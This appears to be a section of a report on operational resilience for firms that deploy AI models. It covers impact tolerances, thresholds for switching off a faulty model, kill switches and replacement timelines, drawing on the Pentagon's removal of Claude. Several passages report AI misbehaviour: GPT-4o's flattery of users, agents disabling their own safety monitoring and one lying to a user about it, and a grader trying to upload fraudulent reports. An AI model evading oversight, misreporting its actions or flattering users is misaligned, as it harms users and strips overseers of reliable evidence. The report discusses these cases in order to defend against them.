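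The March 2026 review was more favourable. HFW reports that the FCA praised clear methods and reasons, particularly from firms that stated their assumptions, defined thresholds of harm and combined time with other numerical measures. The FCA also approved of firms that used tests and real incidents to adjust their limits. This is sound if the firm learns from an incident how quickly its customers were harmed, but not if it learns only how quickly its engineers worked and moves the limit to match.

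The main weakness, as Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) explains, was that some firms did not make clear when a disruption might harm consumers, as distinct from threatening the integrity of the market. The published summaries differ on what firms should do about it. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026), the fault was that firms lacked distinct limits for the two kinds of harm. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) describes a milder request, that firms be able to identify when each kind would occur. A firm can satisfy both readings by working out separately the point at which each kind of harm would occur and recording both points, even if they are the same.

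These findings come from what firms wrote about themselves, and the summaries do not give the number of firms with each fault. They are reasonable evidence that explanations improved between the two reviews, but much weaker evidence that the limits are right, since a firm can explain clearly why it chose a limit that is too generous.

### Published limits

Few firms appear to publish their limits, which they state in self-assessments written for their boards and supervisors. The clearest public example applies to the financial system as a whole. It was set by the Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that watches for risks to the entire system. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) reports that the committee expects the system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the value date, the day on which they are due, even in severe but plausible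 scenarios. Payments were the only service for which the committee had set such a limit at the time, though it was considering others. The Bank's limit for CHAPS also expires at the end of the day.

The other public figures are the regulators' illustrations, and no firm is bound by them.

| Service | Time | Whose harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical payments across the UK | End of the day they are due | Financial system | Actual limit |
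| Safekeeping of securities | 6 hours | Customers | PRA illustration |
| Safekeeping of securities | 8 hours | The firm | PRA illustration |
| Unnamed service | Within 5 days | Financial system | PRA illustration |

A firm that must restore a service by the end of the day has to plan for losing the model late in the day. If a payments service loses its model at nine in the morning, the firm may have most of a working day to recover, but at three in the afternoon it may have only an hour or two. A fallback that takes four hours to start would be adequate in the morning but too slow in the afternoon.

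The Lloyd's exercise is weak evidence about insurers' limits because Lloyd's does not give the tolerances themselves. After the simulated loss of the broker, 84% of managing agents expected to have stayed within their tolerances, 8% did not, and 8% were unsure. Some agents may have limits longer than two weeks, and others may have shorter ones but expect their workarounds to keep the service at a tolerable level. The agents were also judging their own plans, and Lloyd's warns that manual workarounds are difficult to scale up in a long disruption or in one that affects several brokers at once.

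Nobody appears to have published a limit for a service that depends on an AI model. A firm setting its first limit therefore can't compare it with competitors' limits and has to rely on what it knows about its own customers.

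## Deciding when a misbehaving model should be switched off

The insurer in the triage example can manage without its model for five days before the backlog of claims does intolerable harm. To decide when to switch the model off, the insurer also needs to know how much harm the model does while it stays on.

### Two clocks

The exposure clock runs from when a model begins to produce harmful outputs until somebody corrects it or switches it off. The withdrawal clock measures how long the service then goes without the model. A time limit on outages covers only the withdrawal clock, so a firm that ran a faulty model for a year and replaced it in an afternoon could truthfully report an afternoon's disruption.

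Suppose the triage model normally makes a harmful error in 1% of its 4,000 daily decisions, for instance by putting a family with a flooded house in the routine queue. That is 40 errors a day. If a fault raises the rate to 4%, the model makes 160, which is 120 more than usual. After ten days in which nobody notices, it has made 1,200 extra harmful errors, scattered among 40,000 decisions that staff may have to review. The number of extra errors is:

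extra errors per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to stop)

In some services the harm builds up much faster. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute, and came close to bankruptcy. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Knight's systems had produced messages that gave staff a chance to fix the problem before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts.

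A better-documented case for AI models is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

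OpenAI needed about three days to notice the fault, less than a day to decide, and another day to finish the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short exposure reached many people. The withdrawal left users without a model for almost no time, because they went straight back to the earlier version.

Other faults take far longer to find. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI learned of three June incidents only in August or September. A developer with full access to its own models can therefore take months to notice a problem, and an ordinary deployer should not assume that it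 would be quicker. The cases are weak evidence of how often deployed models misbehave, partly because the six disclosed in September involved unreleased models in training and evaluation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

### Setting a correctness threshold

Shelby argues that the impact tolerance for a service that relies on AI should cover correctness as well as availability. Engineers call it a grey failure when a component keeps running but doesn't work properly, and Shelby considers this the normal way for AI to fail. A firm should therefore define in advance "how bad is too bad", and switch to its fallback when the model gets that bad. The regulators allow tolerances to include other measures alongside time, so a firm can adopt this proposal without waiting for new rules.

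The correctness threshold is the error level at which a running model counts as failed. Like the time limit, it should depend on what users can tolerate. If the triage insurer could find and correct at most 100 harmful errors a day, its threshold would be 100 out of 4,000, or 2.5%. A threshold set slightly above the model's usual error rate would be easier to calculate, but it would be too strict for a model that drafts letters and perhaps too lenient for one that approves payments.

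An average error rate also hides rare but serious failures. If a model discloses one customer's medical records, its error rate that day is still tiny. The insurer therefore needs a short list of events that count as failure the first time they happen, such as disclosing confidential data or making an unauthorised payment.

Shelby recommends monitoring for changes in the data a model receives, and validating its outputs against test cases. For the insurer, that would mean at least three kinds of check:

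- Checks on inputs compare today's claims with those the model handled well in the past. A sudden rise in claims from a new region is a warning, even if no error has come to light yet.
- Test cases with known answers, which Shelby calls canary sets, are old claims that experienced staff have already triaged. The insurer runs them through the model every day and counts the wrong answers.
- Sampled human review takes a random selection of the day's real claims, and staff triage them without seeing the model's answer.

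Test cases are easy to run and will often reveal that the model has changed, but they can't reveal that the claims have changed. Checks on inputs can detect a change in the claims but not in the model. Human review can catch both problems if the reviewers can recognise an error. That is realistic for triage, but a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays, so it has to rely more on input checks. Shelby also warns that a model may give different answers to identical inputs. One changed answer on a test case therefore proves little, and it is better to run each case several times and track the overall rate.

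Sample size strongly affects both the chance of catching a fault and the frequency of false alarms. Suppose staff review 200 claims a day and raise an alarm if more than 2.5% contain a harmful error, which means six or more claims. If the model's true error rate has risen to 4%, they have an 81% chance of catching the fault on the first day. At the normal rate of 1%, they will raise a false alarm about once every two months. If they review only 50 claims a day, the same threshold means two or more claims with errors. The chance of catching the fault on the first day drops to 60%, and false alarms occur about every 11 days.

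Reviewing 200 claims would occupy almost seven of the insurer's trained staff for a day, since each can triage 30 a day. That is expensive, but each day of delay allows another 120 harmful errors. The insurer should also expect more false alarms than these figures indicate, because they were calculated as if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance after a storm brings in unusual claims.

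A threshold works only for faults that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's checks before releasing the GPT-4o update did not include a test for flattery. The update did well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A deployer can give its staff a way to report that something seems wrong, and treat several such reports as a reason to take a larger sample, even when every measured rate looks normal.

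### Models behind a developer's interface

Shelby concedes that these checks are much harder for a model that a firm can access only through an outside developer's interface. The firm can't inspect the model, and the version may change without notice. Shelby hopes that UK authorities' work on how developers and deployers share responsibility will settle who should do the monitoring.

The difficulty is only partial, because the deployer still sees everything it sends and receives and can run all three kinds of check from outside. Test cases are especially useful, because a sudden change in the results may be the only sign of a new version. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected users to find it fairly subtle.

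A deployer can't see the cause of a fault, or whether the developer has met the same problem elsewhere. Developers have no settled practice for sharing this information. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, on the grounds that the incident resembled others it had already shared. The company then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Until standards for sharing incidents exist, a deployer should assume that it will have to find the fault through its own checks.

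### Comparing the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping

A firm that finds a fault can leave the model running, switch the service to its fallback, or suspend the service. The PRA accepts that suspension can be the least harmful choice, and it expects firms setting a tolerance to consider the circumstances in which they might decide not to resume a service within it. During an incident, managers should weigh the tolerance alongside other information. But the guidance offers no method for weighing the harm of suspending a service against the harm of continuing it.

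A simple rule is to withdraw the model when another day of its errors would do more harm than another day without it. Here, the faulty model makes 120 extra harmful errors a day, and that harm stays constant unless the fault gets worse. The harm from withdrawal starts small and grows with the backlog. The triage staff can handle 1,800 of the 4,000 daily claims, so the backlog grows by 2,200 a day.

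| Days without the model | Claims waiting | Longest wait | Claims waiting per daily error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 0.55 days | 18 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 1.65 days | 55 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 2.75 days | 92 |
| 7 | 15,400 | 3.85 days | 128 |

With the model off on day 3, the insurer makes 55 households wait an extra day for each harmful error it avoids. Such an error might leave an urgent claim in the wrong queue for three weeks. Harm does not grow evenly with time, so the insurer should not decide by adding up days of waiting, which would favor leaving the model on because 21 days is less than 55. The insurer has already judged that households can bear a wait of up to 2.75 days for triage. Everyone in the day-3 queue has waited less than two days, while a family that spends three weeks in a flooded house is far beyond the limit.

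Stopping is therefore easier to justify inside the limit. The insurer accepts a delay it has already found tolerable, and can mostly make up for afterwards, to prevent errors that may do lasting damage.

After day 5, the balance of harm shifts. By day 7, about 4,400 of the waiting claims are more than 2.75 days old, and the number grows by 2,200 every day. Most of those households will suffer less than a family whose urgent claim has gone astray, but they far outnumber the 120 that the fault would harm each day. For a fault of this size, the insurer should by then have enlarged its fallback or brought the model back for part of the work. If the model were instead sending payments to fraudsters, the insurer should keep the model off, accept having breached its tolerance, and concentrate on helping the people who have waited longest.

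The insurer also has to consider how long the repair will take. If the developer expects to need a month, managers know on the first day that the withdrawal will exceed the limit. They then have a reason to start enlarging the fallback at once, but a long repair does not make the errors less harmful. A longer stop also leaves a longer queue to clear, so tripling its length multiplies total waiting time by about nine.

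The comparison also depends on the quality of the fallback. The figures above assume that staff make harmful errors no more often than the model did when it was working properly. If out-of-practice staff made them in 3% of cases, using staff to replace a model that made them in 4% would lower the error rate by only one percentage point, which would hardly justify a queue of thousands.

### When the alarm may be false

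Managers will rarely be certain that a fault is real when they have to decide, and if they wait for proof they will usually act too late. Suppose the insurer considers the day-3 exchange fair, so that avoiding one harmful error is worth 55 extra days of waiting, spread over many customers. A one-day stop adds about 2,440 days of waiting in total, provided the model then keeps up with new claims while the 60 triage staff clear the queue. If the fault is real, the stop avoids 120 errors, which the insurer values at 6,600 days of waiting. Stopping for a day to investigate is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 37%.

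If the insurer stopped the model at every alarm, a daily sample of 200 claims would still lead it to stop a healthy model about six times a year, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. If it took a second sample of 200 on the same day and stopped the model only when both samples exceeded the threshold, it would stop a healthy model about once in ten years. It would still catch a real rise to 4% on the first day about two times in three.

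Some alarms come from the developer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem. According to the guide, the monitor can miss problems and can also flag legitimate activity, so a flag is only a reason to review what the agent did. A deployer that uses such a monitor needs people available for these reviews. It should also count stopped conversations as disruption to its service, since the developer's software can stop them without the deployer's approval.

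### Measures short of a full stop

The insurer often has options besides leaving the model on or switching it off. A rollback is the obvious first option if the earlier version does not have the fault, and the insurer can check this with its test cases before it switches. The GPT-4o case suggests that even a developer with the previous version at hand may need a day to restore it. Changing the model's instructions is faster, and OpenAI did this to limit the harm while it prepared the rollback.

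The insurer can also divide the work. If staff take 1,800 claims a day and the model keeps the other 2,200, no queue builds up and the extra harmful errors drop from 120 a day to 66. The result is much better if the insurer knows which types of claim the model is getting wrong. Suppose all the extra errors come from water-damage claims, of which 1,500 arrive each day. Staff could handle them all, and the model could safely continue with the rest. Reviewers should therefore record the type of each claim they sample, because an overall error rate would not show which types are affected.

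Another option is human approval, in which the model proposes an answer and a person confirms it. If checking a proposal takes half as long as triaging a claim from scratch, the 60 staff can check 3,600 a day. The queue then grows by only 400 a day and takes more than 27 days to reach the limit. But 96 out of 100 proposals are free of harmful errors, so a tired reviewer may begin to approve them all. The insurer can test for this by slipping in a few proposals it knows are wrong.

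When an agent can act as well as advise, narrowing its permissions is usually the quickest measure. An agent that is allowed to recommend a payment but not make it can still do most of its work, and its mistakes become easier to catch. OpenAI advises companies to keep human approval for consequential actions, even when its monitor is running.

### Who may order a stop

Many organisations have not settled any of this. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed it could do so within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. The poll measures only what respondents know,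 and some of their colleagues may know more, but a process that security staff don't know about is of little use in an emergency.

Automated trading has had detailed shutdown rules for years. In its 2018 guidance on algorithmic trading, the PRA expects firms to have kill switches, which stop trading automatically or on a person's order. Only a person can restart trading. A firm must assign an owner to these controls, document what to consider when stopping and restarting, and identify who may restart trading. It must also decide what happens to orders already placed and periodically check how fast the switch works. *Resilience of trading systems*, a chapter of UK trading law, includes arrangements for shutting down an algorithm in the firm's business continuity plan.

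Most of this also applies to other AI models. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because a mistaken stop leaves the triage insurer with at most a day's backlog if somebody reviews it promptly, while a mistaken restart begins another period of exposure to harmful errors. The insurer might let any duty manager stop the model, but require the head of claims and the risk department to agree before it restarts. If only a weekly committee could order a stop, the insurer might make up to 840 extra harmful errors before the committee met.

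The people who depend on the model to meet their targets should not be the only ones with authority to switch it off. Under the PRA's trading guidance, the risk management function must be able to challenge and ultimately restrict an algorithm. Under the PRA's resilience guidance, plans should also identify the decision makers and explain how to reach them. This matters when a problem is found at the weekend, as when OpenAI's staff recognised the problem with GPT-4o on a Sunday.

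Where harm builds up in minutes, no person can decide quickly enough. Knight had not linked its trading accounts to its capital limits, so orders kept going out after the firm had exceeded those limits, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The regulator also alleged that Knight gave its employees too little guidance on what to do if its code malfunctioned. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports that the company later introduced automated controls to shut down trading at set thresholds. A bank whose agents make payments probably needs something similar, such as an hourly cap on the total they can send. The triage insurer, with about five extra harmful errors an hour, can leave the decision to a manager.

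Managers also decide better before an incident than during one. If a manager switches the model off, the angry customers are visible at once and everyone knows who caused the delay, whereas families the model put in the wrong queue may not learn of the mistake for weeks. A manager under pressure will therefore tend to leave the model on. A written threshold gives that manager a reason to switch it off that colleagues have already accepted.

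### When the model seems to have hidden what it did

All these calculations assume that the fault is an ordinary error, so a sample of the model's work fairly represents the rest. That assumption fails if the model has evaded its controls or misreported its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

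A deployer needs to know whether it can still rely on its evidence about a model, and it can decide this without settling whether the model intended to deceive anyone. If a model misclassifies flood claims, its good results on theft claims remain informative. But if it has concealed an action, its past test results may show only how it behaves during testing, and its own account of events is very weak evidence. The true error rate might then be far above the measured 4%, and the insurer could no longer calculate the daily harm of leaving the model on.

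*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the evaluation organisation METR, scores each incident separately on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent exceeded what its user wanted. Deployers can sort cases the same way. Overreach without concealment may call for narrower permissions and closer review. If an agent conceals what it did, the deployer should stop it immediately, without waiting for a threshold, at least if the agent can move money, change records or alter its own monitoring. Investigators should work from logs that the agent could not edit. They should also be careful about using another model to check the agent's behaviour, since Forlini describes a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports.

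This standard will sometimes stop a model that has made an innocent mistake, but it is still reasonable for agents with wide permissions, because the harm they could do has no obvious upper bound. A model that only sorts claims into queues and has no other access is much less dangerous, so it may be enough to require human approval of its decisions for a day while staff investigate.

The conditions for a restart also have to be stricter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. A deployer can likewise refuse to restart a model on the basis of the old tests,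 since the model had passed them before it misbehaved.

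## Replacing the model and what makes it slow

The triage insurer's staff can cover for a withdrawn model for five days, or ten if fixed rules sort the simplest claims. Whether that is long enough depends on how soon another model can take over. Swapping one model for another on a classified military network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Yet the US Defense Department needed more than seven months in 2026 to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, and spent nearly all of that time on work other than the swap itself.

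### The steps of a replacement

The deployer first has to choose a model. If it has no candidate in mind, it must compare products, prices and terms, which can take weeks. An organisation that already deals with several developers can be much quicker. A Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. The department already had a contract with Google, which probably explains much of the speed.

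Changing the connection means pointing the deployer's software at the new model and adjusting the format of requests and replies. This step takes minutes, or perhaps a day or two if the old connection is scattered through many programs.

Rewriting prompts and tools usually takes longer. A prompt is the written instruction a model receives, and staff may have spent months adjusting it to suit one model. Some prompts tell the model how to use other software, such as a claims database. Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform that the defence software company Palantir supplies to the US military, contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software (Air Force Times, 2026). The work goes faster if somebody recorded the reason for each instruction.

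Testing shows whether the new model is good enough for this job. The insurer's correctness threshold is a harmful error in 2.5% of claims. Suppose it runs 1,000 old claims with known answers through the new model and accepts the model if it makes no more than 16 harmful errors. A model with a true error rate of 2.5% would pass less than 5% of the time, while a model with a rate of 1% would pass about 97% of the time. A test of 100 claims would be far too small, because even if the insurer allowed no errors, the worse model would pass 8% of the time and the better one would fail 63% of the time.

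The replacement model can probably process 1,000 test claims within hours. Working out the right answers would take one person about 33 days at 30 claims a day, and during a withdrawal the people who could do this are busy with the queue. The insurer therefore needs the answers before a withdrawal begins. It should then add the cases that exposed the old model's fault, since a general test may contain none of them.

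Security approval can take longer than everything else combined. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the US government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months on military networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. An insurer's review should be much shorter, but someone must still check where customers' data will go and what the new model can access.

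Users also need retraining, even if the screen looks the same. Each model fails in its own way, as Scientific American explains, and people learn by experience which answers to check. After a change, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's. Kahn worries that people will rely too heavily on the new model at first. The heaviest users are likely to be the most exposed, because they built the most customised workflows. Before staff start to rely on the new model, the insurer could show them 20 or 30 of its wrong answers from the tests.

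The last step is moving live work to the new model. A cautious deployer gives the new model a small share of cases, compares its results with those of staff, and increases the share if the results agree. The deployer also has to decide what to do with cases the old model left half finished.

Suppose the insurer expects these times, with the second column assuming that it chose, connected, tested and approved a spare model in advance:

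| Step | Starting from nothing | With a spare model ready |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | 5 days | 0 |
| Changing the connection | 1 day | 0 |
| Rewriting prompts and tools | 8 days | 0 |
| Testing | 7 days | 1 day |
| Security approval | 20 days | 0 |
| Retraining users | 3 days | 1 day |
| Moving live work | 4 days | 2 days |
| Total, one step at a time | 48 days | 4 days |

Some steps can overlap. If the insurer applies for approval as soon as it has chosen a model, it can connect, rewrite, test and train during the review. Those four jobs take 19 days and the approval takes 20, so the replacement takes 29 days instead of 48. Extra testers would then save no time, because the approval would still take 20 days. If the reviewers insist on seeing the finished system first, most of the overlap disappears.

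A 29-day replacement is still far too slow. The fallback would have to handle about 3,620 claims a day, twice what the 60 staff can manage. With a spare model ready, the backlog reaches 8,800 by the end of the fourth day, within the limit of 11,000. The spare has to be ready beforehand because rushing afterwards could not cut the replacement time from 29 days to five.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

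A contract dispute caused the Pentagon's withdrawal. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

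The department had noticed its dependence only weeks earlier. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, recalled asking in January what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during an operation. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. The department's most sensitive uses of Claude may have been close to irreducible, in the dependency register's terms.

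*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) reports that people familiar with the dispute expected the military to wait at least three months for an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and said that replacing the capability could take twelve months or longer. They said the work would involve reconfiguring the data fed into the models, re-examining how to share data with the intelligence agencies, and checking that the replacements performed as expected. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the tools in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

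Hegseth's six-month period would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March started a new 180-day period ending on 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the order then reached contractors. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July, its research laboratory wrote to contractors, telling them to report every use by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Passing the order down had taken 98 of the 180 days, and the laboratory kept the last 28 for paperwork before the department's deadline, so a contractor that first heard of the order from this letter had only 54 days to comply.

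Some of those contractors might have struggled to comply, because products they had bought from other companies could contain Claude without their knowing. In August, the Air Force told contractors that they did not have to remove Anthropic's products. A Pentagon official described this as temporary. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on just one language model.

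Officials' figures for progress are inconsistent. In August they said that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude for Government had changed to other models, and that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools. On 10 September, Michael put the figure at about 90%, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". The August figure may be a share of systems and the September figure a share of classified work. If so, a few heavily used systems that hadn't yet moved could account for the difference.

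The department confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until the start of that month, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the BBC's findings. These sources described Claude as part of the military's main intelligence and data system, which sounds like Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, unless Claude remained in a connected system or in a few workflows that he did not count. Michael had an interest in presenting the removal as smooth, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is uncertain when Maven stopped using Claude.

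Even the October announcement may not have covered everything. The department's chief information officer could exempt critical national security work that had "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In August, the National Security Agency was still experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in computer networks. An organisation that needs such exceptions has discovered rather late which dependencies it cannot remove.

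It is also unclear how much the change disrupted the people doing the work. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that there had been no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In March, however, an official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in tools such as Excel, and a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These accounts may all be true, since service could have been poor in March and good by September. Sankar and Michael were both partly responsible for the work they described, and neither gave measurements.

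### What carries over to a misbehaving model

The Pentagon trusted Claude's answers enough to keep using them in a war while it prepared the alternatives. A deployer that withdraws a model for misbehaviour may lose it on the first day. It would then have to prepare a replacement without the old model to compare against, while a fallback ran the service. Seven months is therefore reasonable evidence of how long a large organisation may need a fallback, but a poor guide to how long a service would be disrupted.

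Some of the delay came from the dispute between the government and Anthropic. Reuters found that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, in some cases because they were still building workflows with it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, expecting the two sides to settle. Officials also had to choose between moving quickly to another developer and keeping it easy to return to Claude. People would probably be less inclined to wait if a model had leaked data, although staff who like the model and have not seen its errors may still resist.

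The court case also encouraged waiting. An appeals court upheld the ban in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, according to a later article by Vincent. However, a deployer acting on its own evidence of misbehaviour does not have to wait for a court ruling.

Other causes of delay would affect almost any large deployer. The order took weeks to pass through each level, suppliers' products contained models that customers couldn't see, and people had built workflows around one developer's tools. The department's security rules are stricter than most, but few companies could match its budget or its power to order suppliers to comply. On balance, an insurer should expect to replace a model faster than the Pentagon, but not fast enough to rely on a replacement it hasn't chosen yet.

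If Michael's 90% is roughly right, Saunders's forecast of 12 to 18 months was too long for most of the work, though it may have been accurate for some systems. The department has not said publicly whether it shortened its usual reviews. Replacing a system without testing the new one moves the risk from the withdrawal to the use of the replacement.

### What holds a deployer to one model

Lock-in is the set of costs and delays that keep a deployer with its current model or developer. Some of it comes from software. If fifty programs each connect directly to one developer, engineers must change all fifty to switch. A common interface, a layer of software through which every program reaches whichever model is in use, reduces this to one change. But it speeds up only the reconnection, which was already quick, and if the interface fails, the deployer loses access to every model behind it.

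Prompts and workflows are harder to move. Developers at the Pentagon were frustrated because changing to new AI agents would mean losing the ones they had built to search large amounts of data. A deployer can keep its own copies of prompts, tool descriptions and test cases in a form that doesn't depend on one developer's product. It can also record what each task requires, such as "a flooded home is always urgent", separately from the wording that gets a particular model to comply, because the next model may need different wording to meet the same requirement.

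Tests matter more than prompts to how quickly a model can be replaced. An engineer with good test cases can rewrite a prompt, see which tests fail and try again, perhaps several times in an afternoon. Without tests, the engineer has to wait for someone to judge each new wording.

Customised models are harder to replace. If a deployer has trained a model further on its own records, it usually can't transfer the result to another developer's model. It can repeat the training on the new model if it has kept the records and the correct answers used in training, so it should store those outside the developer's service.

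The cloud provider can add to the lock-in. A defence official told Defense One that Claude had reached classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's system. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. A deployer that uses only one cloud can most easily add a spare model there, but an outage of that cloud would then stop both models. Putting the spare on another cloud avoids this but requires a second security review.

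The last source of delay is habit. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and said other developers had been less active in sending engineers to work alongside customers. Such help improves a service, but knowledge of how it works stays with the developer's staff. The deployer can have its own employees document and maintain what the visiting engineers build. Sankar said that people who build applications on Palantir's platform now choose among models from several developers, which should also weaken the habit of relying on one.

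### Notice, and the return of GPT-4o

Developers retire models routinely, so every deployer will eventually have to replace one. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated (announced the retirement of) most models around a year after release. Notice periods vary widely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days. Companies that host other developers' models have their own schedules. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch, and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives 14 days' notice.

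| Company | Normal notice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months | Shorter for safety or compliance |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | At least 3 months | Shorter for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic, public models | At least 60 days | Cloud platforms may use other dates |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Emergency retirement at shorter notice |
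| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May follow the schedule of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic |

The insurer's 29-day replacement fits within 60 days but not 14. If the insurer had to do the steps one after another, the replacement would take 48 days, leaving little room within the 60 for a failed test. The exceptions matter more when a model misbehaves, because a serious safety problem is the kind of reason OpenAI or Microsoft might have for withdrawing a model early. A deployer can plan an ordinary replacement around the notice period, but it can't count on any notice when the model's behaviour is the problem.

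Published notice periods can also change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page gave a notice period of at least six months. In October 2026, a user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that OpenAI was shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 January 2027 without the required notice. One complaint is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its own rule, but it gives deployers good reason to put the notice period in their contracts.

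An earlier and much larger dispute over GPT-4o began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's manner and others because their workflows depended on it. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Because the company had moved everyone to GPT-5 at once, it learned what people valued in GPT-4o only after removing it.

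The later retirement was more gradual. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but let business and education customers keep it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. VentureBeat reports that developers who used the model's chat version through their own software had about three months to move. Because the retirement date depended on how a customer used the model, the dependency register should record how each model is accessed as well as its name.

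OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back because nothing had gone wrong with it. When a model is withdrawn for misbehaviour, user complaints are a poor reason to restore it. They may even be misleading, since people can be fond of a model for the behaviour that makes it harmful, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn four months earlier.

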